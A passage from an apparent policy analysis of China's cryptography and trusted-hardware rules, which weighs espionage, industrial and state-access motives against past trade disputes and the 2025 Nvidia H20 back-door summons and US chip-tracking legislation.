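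The Carnegie Endowment holds that Chinese leaders have regarded technology as strategic since the 1950s. If so, even the "economic" rules of 1999 were partly about national power, and the change after 2013 may have been in the reasons leaders gave in public.

Laskai and Segal's account also conflicts with the doctrine that security and industrial policy are the same thing. In their account, economic aims outweighed security in 2003 and later fell behind it, a comparison that would be impossible if the two were the same. A researcher who accepts the table has therefore already separated the motives, at least roughly. The table does show that a rule's original purpose is a poor guide to why China keeps it today.

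### Two opposed forecasts

Two pairs of researchers agreed that China's economic and security aims had become entangled and drew opposite conclusions about how China would behave.

In *China's long game in techno-nationalism*, Ahmed and Weber find a three-step pattern. The government proposes a sweeping and vague rule in the name of national security. When foreign companies and governments protest, it suspends or postpones the rule but keeps it on the books. Later, when attention has moved on, it passes a modified version and enforces part of it. Ahmed and Weber expected the mix of economic and security aims to keep producing overambitious rules that the top leaders were privately willing to suspend, scale back or enforce loosely.

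Ferracane and Lee-Makiyama expected the mix of motives to make the rules harder to change. In 2017 they counted 76 Chinese measures restricting digital trade. Of these, 54 dated from after 2007, including 27 from the three years before the study. Many had begun as technical or fiscal rules and later acquired a security purpose, which tended to overtake the commercial one. They argue that governments bargain over commercial aims in trade talks but not over national security, because a different part of the state handles security and more trade doesn't remove the threat. Retaliation also works badly, because it mostly hits Chinese exporters of telecommunications and computer equipment, who aren't always the companies that the rules protect.

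The disagreement is about how leaders weigh the aims. Suppose a rule brings a benefit of $e$ to Chinese industry and $s$ to national security, and keeping it under foreign pressure does harm $c$. If leaders add up the benefits, they drop the rule once $c > e + s$. Each extra motive increases the pressure needed, but enough pressure still works, as Ahmed and Weber's forecast requires. If leaders won't trade security for anything else, they keep the rule however large $c$ is, and Ferracane and Lee-Makiyama are right.

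The Cryptography Law, which took effect in January 2020, was an early test. The first draft left out the exemption for products in which encryption is only a secondary function, and foreign companies expected to be shut out further. But the final law loosened the rules for commercial encryption. This looks like the retreat that Ahmed and Weber predicted. Ferracane and Lee-Makiyama had counted China's encryption rules among its security measures and saw little sign that China would soften those measures, so on this point they were wrong.

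They were partly right, though, because the law kept stricter requirements for state secrets and critical infrastructure, where the security case is strongest. China may also have changed the rule for its own benefit, rather than as a negotiating concession to foreign pressure. Laskai and Segal think officials had concluded that shutting out foreign companies no longer helped. China was behind in the encryption that blockchain needs and wanted foreign expertise, and heavy regulation had discouraged companies from encrypting their data.

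The two forecasts are also closer than they first appear. Ahmed and Weber expected the boldest version of each rule to fail but weaker versions to accumulate. Ferracane and Lee-Makiyama counted restrictions, and that count can rise even as China withdraws its most extreme proposals. They also thought China could give way on security if the other side acted to build trust, or if refusing would leave China less secure, and doubted only that commercial offers would be enough.

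### Whether the view can be wrong

The doctrine can explain almost anything China does, because a tighter rule can be explained as protecting security and a looser one as promoting development, which Xi said must advance in step with security. Testing the doctrine requires finding something that it rules out.

If dependence is the danger, the doctrine should rule out a foreign chip in a sensitive system whenever a good Chinese one is available, even if the foreign chip has been inspected. If China regularly bought inspected foreign roots of trust for its power grid while comparable Chinese ones were on sale, that would count heavily against the doctrine.

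The rule on algorithms is a problem for this argument. No government can cut off China's access to AES, because the cipher is public and Chinese companies can build it into their own chips without permission. Dependence on foreign suppliers therefore can't explain why critical infrastructure has to use algorithms approved by the State Cryptography Administration. Fear of a hidden weakness could explain it, as could a wish to promote Chinese standards. Those two motives are different, and in this case both can be distinguished from the doctrine about foreign dependence.

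Outsiders with enough documents could test the argument from rivalry between agencies. If it is right, rules written by several agencies should contain more conflicting aims than rules written by one, and the conflicts should become rarer as Xi centralises power. Drafting records showing that a single agency asked for every clause would count against it.

Later rules give modest support to Laskai and Segal's account. If security became more important after 2013, those rules should focus less on royalties and more on who can tamper with the hardware. The 2018 draft of the MLPS, which dropped the demand for Chinese intellectual property, and the procurement standards for processors both fit this prediction. The 2025 rules for critical infrastructure fit less well because they focus on algorithms.

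Enforcement might be a better test of motive than the wording of the rules. In Current Digest of the Chinese Press (2026), a scholar describes how selective implementation helps Chinese leaders when their objectives conflict. The scholar's examples are corruption and the environment, and anti-corruption enforcement is stronger in sectors that national reforms have made a priority. The same could be true of security chips. If espionage is the main worry, officials should enforce the rules most strictly where a breach would do the most damage, even if the available Chinese chips are mediocre. If industry comes first, they should be strictest where Chinese chips are ready to sell, even in systems of little interest to spies. If they are strict only where a breach would be very damaging and Chinese chips are ready, that would be good evidence that the two motives work together. Laskai and Segal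 report that enforcement of the MLPS has been uneven, but they don't break it down by sector.

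## What China has conceded in past disputes

Foreign governments and companies have repeatedly challenged China's rules on cryptography and trusted hardware since 1999, and China has often backed down. These concessions are evidence of China's motives, because a government under pressure tends to give up what it values least. But they can also mislead, because a government may give up whatever the other side attacks hardest.

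### What each explanation predicts

If China mainly fears foreign espionage, it should hold out longest where a breach would do the most damage, such as government offices and power grids. It should also care most about design, manufacture and firmware, the layers where a back door can hide. It should give way easily on consumer goods and royalties, and it might admit a foreign product if allowed to inspect it thoroughly. Its positions should have hardened after June 2013, when the Snowden leaks began.

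If China mainly wants to build up its industry, it will probably drop a rule when the threatened loss of trade or supplies outweighs what Chinese companies would gain from it, and try again when those companies are stronger. It will probably also want Chinese algorithms in international standards, because that helps its exporters.

If China mainly wants access to data, it would probably defend its control over keys. It could let a foreign company design the chip as long as Chinese investigators could get the keys, but it would probably resist concessions on mobile phones and other products that people use for private messages. A government mainly worried about spies would probably drop its demands on those products first, so consumer goods are a good way to distinguish between the two motives.

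Researchers who think the motives are mixed make different predictions. Ahmed and Weber, in *China’s long game in techno-nationalism*, expect China to retreat and then return with a milder rule. Ferracane and Lee-Makiyama argue in their ECIPE paper that restrictions tied to public order and national security are harder to negotiate. Chinese officials gave security reasons for several of the rules discussed here, so frequent retreats would count against Ferracane and Lee-Makiyama's argument.

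### The 1999 directive and the chip in the laptop

The 1999 directive originally covered almost everyone who used encryption in China. The Christian Science Monitor's *Business lobby gets China to soften software law* reported in March 2000 that it would have required mobile phone makers to hire Chinese firms to supply their encryption, and even travellers to register their software before entering the country. Users were also supposed to hand over "secret codes". The newspaper took this to mean that the state would keep everyone's keys and could monitor all electronic communications. But companies objected to giving up proprietary information, which sounds more like source code, so the newspaper may have overstated the demand.

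Few companies registered by the deadline of 31 January 2000. Some said they would rather close their Chinese operations, and business groups lobbied officials. In March the encryption commission sent American business organisations a letter of "clarification". The letter exempted mobile phones and Microsoft Windows, according to Pottinger (2000) in *China Eases Rules on Encryption Software*. The rules now covered only specialised hardware and software with encryption as a core function. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a European industry association, says companies relied on that wording from then on.

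China's decision in 2000 to exempt phones and Windows counts against the access explanation, because a government that mainly wanted to read private communications would have exempted those products last. China later got much of this access through laws that oblige companies to help the police, but officials in 2000 couldn't have counted on those laws, because the first of them came 15 years later.

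China kept the approval process for products whose core function is encryption. Laptops were exempt, but they contained a security chip, the TPM, that still needed approval. This is presumably how OSCCA, the encryption regulator, could fine Hewlett-Packard in 2005. The requirement covered the whole chip, and the laptops were ordinary commercial goods. Laskai and Segal mention no foreign campaign over the fine and no concession. Hewlett-Packard could also comply easily by selling the laptops without the chip.

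### WAPI and the order of events

WAPI, the wireless standard that China made mandatory in 2003, required Chinese algorithms in every wireless device and an approved Chinese partner for every foreign company that installed it. Laskai and Segal write that China scrapped the rule only after the United States had threatened a WTO case and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had rejected WAPI. Reports from the time put the ISO vote later:

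1. In 2003 China published the rules.
2. Intel announced that it would stop shipping its Centrino WiFi chip, which by one estimate was in half of all laptops in China, and the US government threatened a WTO case. Laskai and Segal mention Intel's threat first but date neither.
3. China suspended the rule in 2004 or 2005. A cable from the U.S. Embassy Beijing (2008) treats WAPI as a precedent from 2004 and describes the rule as "suspended indefinitely". Redmond Channel Partner's *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected*, published in March 2006, says China dropped the effort "last year".
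4. ISO's members rejected WAPI in a ballot that closed on 7 March 2006. IT World Canada gives the result as eight in favour and 17 against, while the rival American standard, 802.11i, passed by 24 to three.

The ISO vote therefore can't have caused the retreat. Intel's threat and the prospect of a trade case are much more likely causes. Both made the rule harder for China to keep, but neither addressed its claim that WAPI was more secure.

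China seems to have gone to ISO as another way to promote WAPI. InformationWeek describes intense lobbying during the five-month ballot, in which the IEEE, the American engineering body behind 802.11i, published detailed arguments against WAPI and the Chinese side answered angrily. Some members who voted no objected that outsiders had no part in developing WAPI and that China had released too little information about it.

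Chinese officials said the defeat would not affect WAPI's use at home, and 22 companies, including Lenovo and Huawei, formed a group to promote it. In 2009 the China National Body, which represents the country at ISO, was still rebutting the IEEE's objections. Apple and Dell eventually sold phones that supported both WAPI and ordinary WiFi. China lost the mandate but got foreign companies to build its standard into their phones, which fits an industrial motive well.

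### Source code in 2008, a cipher in 2013

The embassy's cable also describes a dispute in which Chinese officials named the demands they would relax. In August 2007 China notified the WTO of a plan to make testing and certification compulsory for 13 kinds of product, including firewalls, secure routers, operating systems for smart cards and anti-spam software. Timothy Wineland, an American trade negotiator, went to Beijing in May 2008 to argue against the plan, and told Chinese officials that no country required such certification for ordinary commercial products.

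Qiang Zhijun, a director at the encryption commission, said that products could use foreign algorithms instead of Chinese ones if the algorithms were public and passed the tests. But she said four of the 13 product categories would need a source-code review in the commission's laboratories whichever algorithms they used, and she expected the list to grow. Liu Weijun of the certification agency was willing to discuss a later start than May 2009. He defended the source-code review by comparing it to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products that also requires code review at its higher levels.

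The espionage explanation predicts this, because reviewers can look for back doors by reading the code, while requiring a Chinese cipher does little to prevent them. The industrial explanation also accounts for the code review, since the code would be valuable to a Chinese competitor, but it explains the offer on algorithms less well. The offer may not be reliable evidence, though. It was a spoken assurance recorded by the other side, and Li and Liu reported in 2015 that products containing cryptography, including TPM chips, had to use Chinese algorithms to get a certificate. Either the assurance never applied to security chips or officials didn't keep it.

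The next dispute concerned only an algorithm, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' cipher ZUC, which OSCCA made mandatory for 4G mobile equipment in 2011. Unlike WAPI, ZUC was accepted abroad. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute approved it in 2011, and 3GPP, the body that writes global mobile standards, adopted it as an option. After more foreign protests, China agreed at a 2013 meeting of the US–China Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade not to make ZUC a condition of selling in China.

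Laskai and Segal point out that a mandate in the world's largest mobile phone market would have given companies a reason to adopt ZUC elsewhere. By 2013 the cipher was already part of the international standard, so China could drop the mandate and keep part of the benefit. China made the commitment in the year of the Snowden leaks, and it covered a sensitive technology, telecommunications. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leaks simply made China more fearful and less willing to compromise. The concession would make more sense if officials thought the choice of cipher had little to do with the danger the leaks described.

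### The bank rules of 2014 and 2015

The rules on bank technology required much more. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, banks would have had to reach 75 per cent "secure and controllable" technology by 2019 and raise the share by at least 15 per cent a year, and an annex set conditions for each kind of device, software and service. Depending on the item, these included Chinese intellectual property, Chinese encryption, local research and servicing, and filing the source code with the banking regulator. Officials also said informally that they expected local manufacture. The rules therefore covered the algorithm and design layers and, at least informally, manufacture.

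Eighteen trade associations wrote to the Communist Party's cyberspace group in January 2015 objecting to the rules, and 31 wrote in April. The American, European and Japanese governments objected separately. China suspended the rules that spring. In June, at its annual economic talks with the United States, it promised to withdraw them and let the public comment on a new draft.

Four months later the insurance regulator published a draft that also required "secure and controllable" technology. After more objections, a revised version in April 2016 removed every reference to Chinese intellectual property and local research, as well as the demand for domestically developed encryption. It still applied the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS), referred to other Chinese encryption requirements, and relied on Chinese certification bodies. The Chamber, which represents the companies that protested,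 was still waiting for the final text when it published its report in 2016.

This looks very like Ahmed and Weber's three steps. The regulators gave up the clauses that named Chinese products most openly, and kept references to other rules that could have a similar effect. The sequence is also a problem for Ferracane and Lee-Makiyama, because the rule had an explicit security purpose, came after the Snowden leaks, and still gave way to trade pressure within months. (China also softened its draft counterterrorism law in 2015.)

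### The vote for TPM 2.0

In June 2015, the month China promised to withdraw the bank rules, the Trusted Computing Group announced that China had voted for TPM 2.0. Its *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) lists 23 countries that approved the specification, including China, Russia and the United States. Germany isn't on the list, and its standards body had asked for the draft to be withdrawn (DIN, 2014). So two years after the Snowden leaks, China endorsed a foreign consortium's design for a root of trust, while an American ally did not. China's vote looks like a major concession and seems to contradict the espionage explanation.

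The standard China approved, TPM 2.0, lets a manufacturer build a chip for China that runs the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4 and still follows the international standard. The previous version, TPM 1.2, became an international standard in 2009, according to the Trusted Computing Group (2009), and relied on a single hash function, SHA-1, in a way that made it hard to replace. In TPM 2.0 each algorithm has an identifying number, which commands use to refer to it. The chip records each boot stage in the same way whether it uses the American SHA-256 or the Chinese SM3. Microsoft's *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015) calls this "cryptographic agility" and says it allows for additional public algorithms "based on market requirements".

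The TPM 2.0 specification included Chinese algorithms by October 2012. *New Trusted HW Standard For Windows 8 To Support Chinese Crypto*, a Slashdot discussion from that month, notes that the newly published text supported algorithms that China had made public about two years before. One reader identified SM3 and SM4 and thought SM2 was missing, probably by oversight. A forum is a weak source, but its readers were describing a document that anyone could download, and in 2015 Li and Liu listed all three algorithms as part of TPM 2.0.

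The consortium can't have added SM3 and SM4 to calm Chinese fears after the Snowden leaks, because the leaks came eight months after it did so. It also didn't add them at the last minute to win China's vote. It submitted TPM 2.0 under a procedure that puts an industry group's published specification to a vote of national standards bodies, so China voted on a text that had included Chinese algorithms for years.

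It is much less certain that the algorithms won the vote. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) says the consortium adds algorithms to meet its members' needs. The consortium does no cryptographic analysis of its own, and a listing isn't an endorsement. New entries start as "Assigned", which gives them a number but doesn't make them mandatory. So SM3 could have been added because a Chinese member wanted it, or because an American company wanted to sell computers in China, without anyone thinking about ISO.

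Russia also voted yes, although it has its own national ciphers and its own reasons to distrust American technology. In 2023, the registry's sections on hash functions and block ciphers included SM3, SM4 and the Japanese cipher Camellia, but still no Russian algorithms. A wary government could evidently approve TPM 2.0 even if it didn't include that government's algorithms. Including Chinese algorithms probably made it easier for China to vote yes, but there is no evidence that China would otherwise have voted no.

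China also gave up very little by voting yes. An ISO standard is voluntary, so China didn't have to admit any foreign chips. The specification defines the commands a TPM must support, but not who makes the chip, certifies it as genuine or signs its updates. A Chinese company could build a TPM 2.0 to its own design in a Chinese factory. Of the five layers, the standard really involved only algorithms, and there the consortium had accommodated China.

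The vote didn't open the Chinese market either. TPMs still needed a Chinese certificate in 2015, and four years later using one in China depended on the government's approval, according to the blog kurtsh (2019). When Microsoft released Windows 11 in October 2021 and required TPM 2.0, many Chinese users couldn't install it because their computers lacked the chip. Ye's *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11* quotes a user who complained that Dell had removed the TPM from laptops sold in China to follow Chinese policy. Yet China had abolished the main approvals for foreign encryption products in 2017. The chips may still have needed a certificate, or computer makers may not have risked changing their designs. Lenovo's server manual suggests that at least some buyers now have a choice.

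China gained recognition for its algorithms abroad while keeping its domestic market closed for years, which best fits the industrial explanation. The vote is also consistent with fear of espionage. A Chinese engineer who feared American back doors could still have voted yes, because agreeing to a public list of commands doesn't require trusting a chip that someone else has made. The vote is little evidence about state access, since it left China free to require key escrow for its own chips.

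The compromise on algorithms may not last. SM2 relies on elliptic curves, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. The Trusted Computing Group has updated TPM 2.0 to support two algorithms designed to resist such attacks, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to Milburn's *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats* (2026). ML-KEM can be used for the endorsement key, which identifies a genuine chip. Both algorithms are among the standards that the United States completed in 2024. China reportedly plans to have its own quantum-resistant standards within three years, according to CSO Online's *Beijing wants its own quantum-resistant encryption standards rather than adopt NIST’s* (2026). The consortium could assign identification numbers to China's new algorithms, as it did for SM3, but until it does, chips that follow the Chinese standards and chips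 that follow the international one may again need different cryptography.

### The offer on critical infrastructure

During the 2019 talks to end the trade war with the United States, Chinese negotiators suggested defining operators of critical information infrastructure by their market share rather than their sector, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Laskai and Segal. China had not yet settled the definition, and this one would have freed many smaller banks, hospitals and telecommunications companies from the stricter rules on procurement and cryptography that apply to these operators.

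Laskai and Segal were writing while the talks were still going on, so they describe an offer rather than a concession. But if the report is right, China was prepared to bargain over how many organisations the rules covered, even in a field where it had a strong security case. It reportedly offered to exempt some operators but not to relax the requirements for the rest. A government afraid of espionage might do this if it thought the largest operators mattered most. If the government was protecting its suppliers, they would lose some customers but keep the biggest.

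### Ordinary goods and sensitive sectors

The table compares the disputes. The layers are an interpretation, as the rules don't use these categories.

| Dispute | Layers demanded | Sector | Pressure | What China dropped | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive No. 273, 1999–2000 | Algorithms, design, manufacture; perhaps keys | Nearly all users of encryption | Companies refused to register and threatened to leave | Control of phones, Windows and other products with encryption as a secondary function | Approval of products with encryption as core function |
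| Hewlett-Packard fine, 2005 | The whole security chip | Ordinary laptops | None recorded | Nothing known | Approval of security chips |
| WAPI, 2003–2006 | Algorithms; access to foreign designs through Chinese partners | All wireless devices | Intel's threat to stop shipments; threat of a WTO case | The mandate | State support; some foreign phones adopted WAPI |
| Certification plan, 2007–2008 | Source code; algorithms not fixed | 13 kinds of security product | American and European objections, partly through the WTO | By May 2008, only the timing | Source-code review |
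| ZUC, 2011–2013 | Algorithm | 4G equipment | Foreign protests and bilateral trade talks | The cipher as a condition of sale | ZUC as an international option |
| Bank rules, 2014–2015 | Algorithms, design, some manufacture | Banks | Trade associations and three major trading partners | The rules themselves | The MLPS and the "secure and controllable" label |
| TPM 2.0 vote, 2015 | None; China was approving a foreign design | All computers with a TPM | None recorded | Nothing at home | Certification of chips |
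| Critical infrastructure, 2019 | Whole products, through security review | Critical infrastructure | Trade war | Reportedly offered a narrower definition | Stricter duties for operators |

At first sight, China gives way on ordinary commercial goods and holds firm in sensitive sectors. It dropped its demands on phones and Windows in 2000, on WiFi devices by 2005 and on 4G equipment in 2013. But it has kept the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS), which covered banks, communications and healthcare, since 2007. The Cryptography Law follows the same pattern. Zhong Lun's *Highlights of China's Officially Enacted Cryptography Law* notes that the law requires security reviews of some purchases by critical infrastructure operators and barely mentions other businesses. The Carnegie Endowment describes the overall result as a considerable liberalisation of commercial cryptography.

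But two of the cases break the pattern. China withdrew its rules for banks, although banking is a sensitive sector. It kept its control of the security chip in laptops, which are ordinary goods, for at least 16 years after the fine on Hewlett-Packard, judging by the missing TPMs in 2021. The laptop case is closest to roots of trust, so it would be unwise to assume that China will relax its rules on security chips just because the buyer is an ordinary company.

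The amount of pressure may explain the outcomes better. China gave way when whole industries or several governments resisted its rules, and when it stood to lose something it needed, such as Intel's chips. Few people outside China had reason to fight over the TPM, because a computer maker could leave out a cheap component and sell the rest of the machine. The omission mostly affected Chinese users, and its effects were hard to notice until Windows 11 required the chip. This explanation fits both exceptions, though it is easy to judge that the pressure was sufficient once China has given way.

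Uneven foreign pressure also makes it harder to infer China's motives from the rules that survived. Foreign negotiators pushed less hard on the most sensitive systems because they thought China was entitled to protect them. In 2008 Wineland told Chinese officials that other countries also required some source code for national security uses, but he objected to extending this to commercial products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce likewise accepts very strict rules for intelligence and military networks. Ahrens argued in *National Security and China’s Information Security Standards* that China could keep the national security exception and still achieve security with the least harm to trade if it discussed its rules openly with other countries. If foreigners mostly left the sensitive rules alone, those rules may have lasted because nobody tested them, and their survival would be weak evidence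 of how firmly China would have defended them.

China has repeatedly dropped requirements to use a particular Chinese algorithm in ordinary products, and its clauses on Chinese intellectual property have tended to disappear from later drafts. It eventually gave up its demands for source code too, in the Cryptography Law of 2019. Through all these disputes it kept the power to test and approve products in its own laboratories. That power can serve any of the motives, because officials can refuse to certify a chip with a back door, a competitor's chip or a chip whose keys the police can't get. Keeping it suggests that officials wanted to decide case by case, which fits a mix of motives better than any single one.

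The disputes since June 2013 count against the prediction that the leaks would make China less willing to compromise. The leaks seem to have had more effect on its demands, which became more ambitious, as the bank rules show. But China still retreated under pressure in 2015, and a new law in 2020 eased the rules for commercial encryption.

### Limits of the record

Eight cases are too few to separate explanations that overlap so much, and one of them is an offer known only from a single newspaper report. The apparent pattern would change if the bank rules were classed as "replaced by something similar" instead of "withdrawn". Most of the accounts come from foreign companies, trade officials and American researchers, who would tend to credit their own pressure for a retreat even when Chinese banks or ministries had objected to the rule for their own reasons.

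These were all trade disputes in which foreigners wanted to sell something in China, and China could concede by letting them. Nobody asked China to install a foreign-controlled device in its computers or to let foreign inspectors rely on reports from its chips. China's willingness to allow the sale of phones with American encryption is weak evidence of whether it would agree to either. The disputes also barely touched two of the five layers. The 1999 directive may have included a demand for keys, but no negotiation recorded here dealt with who certifies a chip as genuine or who signs its firmware.

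Most of the cases date from before 2016, when China had fewer good substitutes for foreign products. Intel's threat worked because half the laptops on sale depended on its chip. A similar threat would be less effective once Chinese suppliers could replace the foreign product.

Some of China's concessions did not fully last. The cable from the American embassy reports that in 2006 and 2007 China again required foreign companies to register the encryption products they used, six years after the clarification had narrowed the rules. CSIS warns that new standards can change the conditions for foreign companies long after a trade dispute has subsided. The "core function" exemption of 2000 also became uncertain. It had no clear place in the 2017 draft of the Cryptography Law, and the 1999 directive remained in force alongside the final law. In 2020 a draft revision of the directive alarmed DIGITALEUROPE,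 which said it would cover nearly all the encryption that industry and consumers used in China.

The final 2023 regulations required some users to buy certified products but left unclear whether any would have to use Chinese algorithms, according to China Law & Practice's *The Evolution and Regulation of Commercial Cryptography* (2023). The 2025 rules settled the question for operators of critical infrastructure, who may use only approved algorithms. Import licensing also continues for encryption that involves national security or the public interest, according to China Justice Observer. Ordinary companies in China still have far more freedom than the 1999 directive allowed, but that freedom depends on how broadly officials interpret "national security" and "the public interest."

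## How China has treated foreign AI chips since 2025

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, an AI chip. This dispute is more relevant to verifying an AI agreement than any earlier one, because it concerns the possibility that a foreign government could remotely locate AI hardware or switch it off.

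Nvidia designed the H20 in late 2023 to comply with American export controls. According to 德正 (2025) in Deutsche Welle, the chip has 15 to 30 per cent of the performance of the H100, Nvidia's flagship, and accounts for 80 per cent of the company's revenue in China. Washington banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July, about two weeks before the summons. Chinese demand was so strong that Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited by Deutsche Welle.

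### The regulator's notice

The regulator asserted that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had come to light, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It added that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking and location features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Citing three laws on cybersecurity and data, the regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks in the H20 and submit supporting documents. The state news agency's English account, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), is milder and reports only that people had alleged serious risks.

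Neither the lawmakers' proposals nor the experts' claims are evidence of a back door in the chips already on sale. The proposals were real but concerned chips that Nvidia had yet to export, and the experts, whom the notice doesn't name, were describing what Nvidia was able to build. The regulator didn't claim to have tested an H20.

Ten days earlier, the Ministry of State Security had warned on its WeChat account that foreign makers might plant back doors in chips during design or manufacture, then use special signals to switch on cameras or collect data. It suggested that people in key confidential positions could use Chinese chips and operating systems. The ministry thus gave espionage as the reason to use Chinese products, and limited its advice to the jobs where a breach would do the most damage.

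A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely fines at no more than 500,000 yuan, which is trivial for Nvidia. The more serious threat was a formal cybersecurity review, like the one that shut the American memory-chip maker Micron out of China's critical infrastructure in 2023.

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its blog post from August 2025, argues against building such features at all. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 NSA design that gave the US government access through key escrow. Researchers found basic flaws in the design. Nvidia did defend optional monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent, arguing that this is quite different from a switch wired into the chip.

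Customers can't confirm Nvidia's denial by testing the chip from outside, for the reasons Hao gave about the TPM. The denial also covers only the chips Nvidia had made by then, so a Chinese official could have believed it and still worried about what Congress would make Nvidia build next.

### What the American bill would require

That worry comes from the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The original text, Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), presents on-chip security mechanisms as a way to detect smuggling, which might let Washington relax its controls on sales to other countries.

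The main duty falls on the Commerce Department. Under an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), the department would have one year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee names several methods that would count:

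- regular audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- regular certificates from an American company that keeps continuous, secure control of the chips;
- location checks by "ping", in which the chip answers a signal.

The department could choose among these methods. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, points out that any one method would satisfy the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The law might therefore lead to a chip that responds to American signals, or only to inspectors who count chips. Rehman also complains that the audits need only be periodic, not random or at short notice, so companies could move incriminating items elsewhere before the auditors arrived.

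All the methods on that list locate chips and none shuts them down, so they support the Chinese complaint about tracking but not the one about remote shutdown.

Tracking would also reveal little about an H20 that a Chinese company had bought legally, since Washington would already know it was in China, but it would reveal much more about chips that Washington has banned from China. Chinese officials may therefore also have objected because tracking threatens the supply of smuggled chips, a reason they would be unlikely to give in a public notice. The security concern still applies, because a chip that has to answer signals from abroad gives outsiders a channel into a Chinese data centre, and the owner can't easily prove that the channel carries only a location.

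Later evidence has made the regulator's claim about mature technology seem more plausible. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that, five days after the summons, a senior American official confirmed the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), so the only evidence of that assurance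 is Foster's account.

The bill has wide support. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records a committee vote of 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. In a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement, the chairman of the House's select committee on China praised the bill for "denying our adversaries access to computing power". It wasn't yet law in mid-November. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it. Congress still had to reconcile that version with the one the House had passed, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

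### What each motive would lead China to do next

Almost any motive could have produced the summons, so China's later conduct is a better test. The table gives rough predictions, all inferred from the explanations discussed earlier. It also includes the possibility that the accusation was a bargaining move in trade talks.

| Main aim | Buyers China should steer away from American AI chips | Response when Washington offers a better chip |
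|---|---|---|
| Protection from espionage | Government, military suppliers and critical infrastructure | Inspect it, and keep it out of sensitive systems however fast it is |
| Building up Chinese industry | Anyone a Chinese chip could serve | Ration it, so that Chinese chipmakers keep their customers |
| Access for the Chinese state | Nobody in particular | Let it in |
| Less dependence on foreign suppliers | Anyone a sudden American ban would hurt | Accept it only as a stopgap |
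| Bargaining leverage | The buyers Nvidia most wants | Relax in return for the offer |

The access explanation predicts very little about how China treats foreign chips, because officials can order a data centre's operator to hand over what it holds, whoever made the chips. A possible exception is confidential computing, a feature of some Nvidia chips that can hide a customer's data even from the data centre's operator. A government that wanted to read all data might object to this feature, but the regulator's notice doesn't mention it.

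### From avoiding the H20 to rationing the H200

In the weeks around the summons, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), which relies on unnamed sources, adds that the guidance was strongest for government and national-security work, whether done by state enterprises or private companies. Officials who feared espionage would single out that work. But the notices went to a range of companies, and the milder discouragement of ordinary commercial use fits an industrial motive better.

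American officials had made it easier to argue for keeping the H20 out of China on industrial grounds, even for Chinese officials who didn't believe it had back doors. When the US lifted its ban on the chip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly described it as no longer advanced and suggested that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after that.

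In November 2025 Reuters reported, again from unnamed sources, that officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. State funding indicates which buyers the government can direct, but it is a poor guide to how sensitive their systems are, since it can pay for a university's computing cluster as well as a ministry's. The rule therefore looks more like an industrial policy purchasing preference than a precaution against spies, although it would also keep foreign chips out of many sensitive systems.

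A much better test came the next month, when President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, an older chip but far more powerful than the H20, in return for a share of the proceeds. Washington then reportedly approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, but actual sales were tiny. H200s bought from within China brought in under 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the three months to July 2026, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), an article from the *New York Times*. The article attributes the low sales to Beijing, which was slow to let its companies buy, partly because it wanted to promote Chinese chips.

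If the approval figure is right, Beijing had replaced Washington as the main obstacle to these sales. The industrial explanation predicts this, while the access explanation predicts the opposite. The word "partly" leaves room for other reasons, and the terms of the sale provide one. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but Trump requires Nvidia to route them through the United States so that the government can collect a 25 per cent tariff. Given the NSA report on opening packages of computer equipment in transit, this detour gives a Chinese security official better grounds for caution than anything in the regulator's notice about the H20.

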